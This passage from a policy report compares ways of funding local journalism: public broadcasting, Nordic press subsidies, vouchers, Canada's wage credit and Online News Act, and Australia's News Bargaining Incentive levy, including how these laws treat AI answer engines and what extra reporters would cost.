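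| Wage tax credit | What publishers spend on reporters | Any publisher that meets the conditions can claim |
| Voucher | A fixed sum per adult | Residents |
| Levy on platforms | A percentage of their revenue | A formula or a public body |
| Forced bargaining | Negotiation or an arbitrator | Mostly the platforms, within legal limits |

### Public broadcasters

CBC/Radio-Canada receives roughly C$1 billion a year, according to Unpublished's *Feds to restructure fund for combating disinformation*. That is about C$24 per Canadian. American public broadcasting used to get about $535 million a year from the federal government, or $1.60 per person. Congress approved that money two years ahead to protect stations from political pressure, but in July 2025 it withdrew two years of approved funding in a single law. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed the money, voted to dissolve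 itself in January 2026.

A broadcaster's budget is a poor measure of how many councils its reporters cover, because it also pays for drama, music and sport. In a more targeted British scheme, the BBC spends up to £8 million a year on about 165 local democracy reporters, who work for local news companies and cover councils. That is up to about £48,000 per reporter. Other news organisations in the scheme, including competitors, can also use their stories. However, large newspaper groups won most of the original contracts.

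### Press subsidies and vouchers

Norway has subsidised newspapers since 1969 and Sweden since 1971. Sweden's original scheme mainly supported the second-largest newspaper in a city, because advertisers preferred the largest and the smaller paper could lose money even with many readers. Officials applied a formula that took no account of what a paper wrote, but a paper could lose its grant by gaining enough readers. Denmark's main grant has depended on editorial costs since 2014, which rewards reporting more directly.

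Vouchers would let residents choose which outlets receive public money. In 2019 a committee at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center proposed giving every American adult $50 a year to donate to news outlets. In a town with 15,000 adults, that comes to $750,000. If the local paper received a tenth of that, it could hire a council reporter. But residents might give their money to a national outlet they enjoy more, and there is little evidence of how people use such vouchers.

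### Tax credits for reporters' wages

Canada gives publishers a tax credit worth 35% of an eligible journalist's pay, up to C$29,750 a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on civic journalism. Publishers get the money even if they owe no tax. *The Government Doubles Down on News Sector Support* (Geist, 2026) reports that the credit paid out roughly C$71 million in 2024 for just over 3,000 journalists, or about C$23,700 each.

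Most of those 3,000 would probably have had jobs anyway. Suppose a newspaper employs ten reporters at C$70,000 each and receives C$245,000 from the credit. If it would otherwise have dismissed one of them, the government has spent C$245,000 to save a C$70,000 job. If it would have dismissed five, each job saved costs the government C$49,000. The credit is cheaper than paying the full salaries of the reporters whose jobs it saves only if it saves at least four of the ten.

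Some American states offer more for new jobs. New York's 2024 law provides $30 million a year for three years and reserves $4 million of it for new hires. Illinois gives publishers $15,000 for each local journalist and another $10,000 if the job is new.

The Canadian credit also requires a publisher to employ at least two journalists, which excludes a paper with a single reporter. Canada has a separate programme, the Local Journalism Initiative, for areas with little coverage. It cost C$19.6 million a year before the 2026 budget, and the publishers' association News Media Canada says it helped hire about 700 journalists in 2023–24. That works out to about C$28,000 each, too little for a full-time salary, so many jobs were probably part-time or lasted less than a year. Other news organisations can republish the stories for free, which fits the argument that reporting is a public good.

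Canada is now spending more on all these schemes. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, reports that the 2026 budget permanently doubled the Local Journalism Initiative, renewed CBC support for two years and extended the tax credit to broadcasters. Before the budget, the government had planned to cut the credit to 25% in 2027. According to Cartt, a Canadian trade publication, private broadcasters expected the extension to bring them about C$100 million a year.

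### Australia's bargaining code and its successor

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 let the government force platforms that carried news to enter arbitration with publishers. The publisher and the platform would each make a final offer, and the arbitrator would normally have to choose one. This discourages extreme offers. If A$6 million were a fair price, a publisher that asked for A$20 million would probably lose to a platform that offered A$4 million.

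The government never had to use this power. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, but it and Google then signed deals with publishers. The deals brought in A$200–250 million a year, according to LSJ's *New laws to make tech companies pay for news will help*, an article by two Australian academics.

But a platform could escape the code by removing news. The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* reports that Meta said in 2024 it would not renew its deals because people didn't come to Facebook for news, while Google renewed many of its own. If the government had tried to force Meta into arbitration, Meta could have blocked news permanently.

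The code's successor, the News Bargaining Incentive, charges large platforms whether or not they carry news. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. It took effect a week later and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*, a page from the Australian tax office. KPMG's *Australia* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- A company pays 2.75% of its Australian digital advertising revenue from search or social media if that revenue exceeds A$250 million and the service has enough users.
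- It can reduce the charge by paying at least eight Australian news groups. Each dollar counts as $1.50, or $2 if the group is small or medium-sized.
- Payments to any one group can cancel no more than 25% of the charge.

Maguire (2026), in *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*, expects the law to cover Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn.

A platform that earned A$4 billion from this advertising and owed A$110 million could cancel the whole charge with A$73.3 million in deals with large publishers. Because the deals are tax-deductible, they would cost the platform only about A$51 million after tax at Australia's 30% company rate, while the charge, which is not deductible, would cost the full A$110 million. The eight-group rule does little for small papers, because the platform could give A$18.3 million each to four large publishers and token sums to four others.

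If the platform doesn't make deals, the money goes into a public fund. The Australian Associated Press, a news agency, and a grants programme for very small publishers get 5% each. Registered publishers share the other 90% according to how many full-time-equivalent editorial workers they employ (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Reporters and editors count, but presenters and opinion writers don't. Each worker at a publisher that is smaller, regional or remote, or that serves diverse communities, counts as 1.2 workers. Publishers must maintain their editorial headcount for the following year.

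The fund would probably do more for reporting than the deals. In the example, it would distribute A$110 million, compared with A$73.3 million through deals, and it would reward publishers for employing reporters. But the law makes deals cheaper for the platform, so the fund may be nearly empty after its first year. It could receive more in that first year because the charge applies retrospectively to a period when some platforms had few qualifying deals.

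The law could also lead to a trade dispute. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the law discriminates against American firms and breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. CCIA also objects that a platform has to pay even if it carries no news. This is true, but otherwise a platform could escape the charge by blocking news.

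### Canada's Online News Act

Canada passed a similar bargaining law in June 2023, and Meta responded that summer by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram. Google instead negotiated a five-year exemption, which the regulator approved in October 2024, and pays C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation (CRTC, 2024). Publishers share the money mainly according to how many hours their journalists work, and the rules limit the CBC to 7% of it.

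In the first year, 459 news businesses received more than C$96 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the Act. That averages about C$209,000 each, enough for two or three reporters. But Geist reports that the distributor paid out C$60 million of it before anybody had verified the claims, and has since tried to recover some invalid payments.

Publishers also lost readers when Meta blocked news. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated in 2024 that publishers' social media engagement had fallen by 43% within a year, even after counting gains on other platforms. Geist reports that some recipients of Google's money told the Act's auditor they had earned more when they could still post news on every social network. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of whether Google's payments outweigh the industry's overall loss.

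Meta's ban may soon end. In November 2026, its Canadian policy chief called the return of news "very likely" (Shankar, *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada*, 2026). MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes a rumoured deal that would exempt Meta from the Act without requiring it to pay for links, after which Meta would resume talks about licensing Canadian news for its AI products. The culture minister refused to discuss the talks, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), and the head of News Media Canada doubts the rumour is true.

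### Which laws reach AI answers

Australia's charge covers AI Overviews only indirectly, through Google's search advertising. *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), by the Australian law firm JWS, explains that the law excludes search services that rely solely or primarily on language models, but covers search engines that use them to summarise results. On that reading, ChatGPT is exempt even when it searches the web. KPMG describes a narrower exemption, for AI services that answer without an underlying search. Even if ChatGPT were covered, OpenAI would owe nothing for it unless its Australian advertising revenue exceeded A$250 million, and subscriptions would not count towards that threshold.

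The exemption could become more important as Google's search changes. Now that AI Overviews and AI Mode are one product, Google might one day argue that its search page relies primarily on a language model. The law's exception for summaries makes that argument difficult now, but the argument will get easier to make if fewer people see an ordinary list of results.

Parliament wrote Canada's Online News Act for services that reproduce news or help people reach it, mostly through links. An AI answer that restates a reporter's facts in new words may do neither. Google's payment under the Act doesn't depend on how many AI answers it shows, and the arrangement expires in 2029. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the Act for AI.

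Tax credits and grants pay for reporters, so lawmakers don't have to define an answer engine or trace which article it used. Unlike a fee for each use, they also don't give an AI company a reason to replace a newspaper with a cheaper source. But public funding doesn't guarantee that answer engines can use the reporting. The BBC, for example, is publicly funded but restricts AI crawlers. A government that wanted better AI answers could require publishers to let crawlers copy the stories it paid for.

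### Whether subsidies produce more reporting

Evidence from France suggests that newspapers' income affects how much they report. When French television began carrying advertisements in the late 1960s, national newspapers had more advertising to lose than local ones. Angelucci and Cagé (2019), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, compared the two groups from 1960 to 1974 and found that the national papers cut back on content that takes the most journalists to produce. A subsidy might have the opposite effect, but an owner who dismisses reporters when income falls may not hire them back when it rises.

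Researchers have less evidence about subsidies themselves. Governments usually offer them to every eligible publisher at once, which leaves no comparison group. Canada may be an exception, because newspapers could claim the wage credit for years before broadcasters could. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare reporting jobs in the two industries before and after each became eligible. They would have to allow for the decline of print, which hurt newspapers much more than broadcasters.

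The best evidence of political influence comes from money that officials hand out as they please. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, studied the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. In months when a newspaper received more government advertising, it gave less space to government corruption, about a quarter of a front page less per month for an increase of one standard deviation in advertising. The study doesn't prove that the money changed the coverage, because the government may also have rewarded papers that were already friendly. Either explanation is a reason not to let ministers choose the recipients.

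Subsidies that follow a formula seem less dangerous. Norway has often ranked first in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index despite decades of subsidies, though it also has strong courts and a wealthy, well-educated public. Postmedia, which owns Canada's conservative National Post, receives money from three federal schemes, and its papers still regularly attack the Liberal government. These examples don't rule out subtler pressure. An editor might, for example, drop a story shortly before the minister reviews the formula.

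### Objections and safeguards

A formula can limit a government's influence over individual publishers, but the government still writes the formula. Australia's communications minister can change the extra weight for regional and small publishers and define which communities count as diverse. Advance funding, another safeguard, didn't save American public broadcasting. A publisher with several sources of income is safer than one that depends on a single grant, so a tax credit that covers a third of a reporter's wages may be less risky than a grant that covers them all.

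Subsidies can also favour large, established publishers. Bell, Rogers and Corus, three big Canadian media companies, will benefit from the extended tax credit. In Australia, a publisher needs annual revenue of at least A$150,000 to register for a share of the main fund. About 35% of the roughly 200 members of an association for local and independent publishers earn less than that. Publishers below the threshold can apply for grants from 5% of the fund, but Parliament rejected proposals to increase that share. UTS also objected that large publishers could make deals with platforms and still claim from the fund, which the final law allows.

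Some of the public money will replace private money. If a government pays C$245,000 towards reporters a newspaper would have kept anyway, the owner can pay out the savings as dividends. Australia's headcount rule makes this harder because a publisher that takes the money must keep its staff, though it can still cancel plans to hire more.

Commercial publishers similarly complain that free news from public broadcasters may discourage people from paying for theirs. In *Crowding Out*, Sehl, Fletcher and Picard (2020) compared countries in the European Union and found little or no sign that commercial media earned less where public broadcasters were stronger. But countries that spend heavily on public media also tend to be rich, which helps commercial publishers, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

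### What local reporters would cost

The median American reporter earned about $60,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Benefits, equipment and some of an editor's time might add 50%, which would bring the cost of employing a reporter to about $90,000 a year.

| Aim in the United States | Extra reporters | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One reporter in every county with no local news source | 238 | $21 million |
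| One more in each of the roughly 1,500 counties with a single source | 1,500 | $135 million |
| As many as the former federal budget for public broadcasting would pay for | 5,900 | $535 million |
| As many local journalists per person as in 2002 | 109,000 | $9.8 billion |

The last figure is about $29 per American, well above the roughly US$17 per person that Canada spends on the CBC. It is also the least certain, because the estimate of 40 local journalists per 100,000 people in 2002 is rough.

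The first two aims together would cost about $156 million a year. A levy at Australia's rate of 2.75% would raise that from $5.7 billion of advertising revenue, a small fraction of what Google earns in the United States. One reporter can't cover every council, school board and court in a county, but could attend the meetings where the most important decisions are likely and ask members afterwards why they voted that way.

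A 35% wage credit for all of the country's roughly 26,500 local journalists would cost about $560 million. For the same money, the government could pay the full cost of about 6,200 reporters and send them to places that have none. To support as many reporters, the credit would have to save at least 6,200 jobs, or 23% of the total. Many of those jobs would be in cities that other journalists already cover. Direct funding is better value if the aim is to cover meetings that would otherwise go unreported. But it gives officials more say over where reporters work, so an independent body would have to choose the places and let local editors choose the stories.
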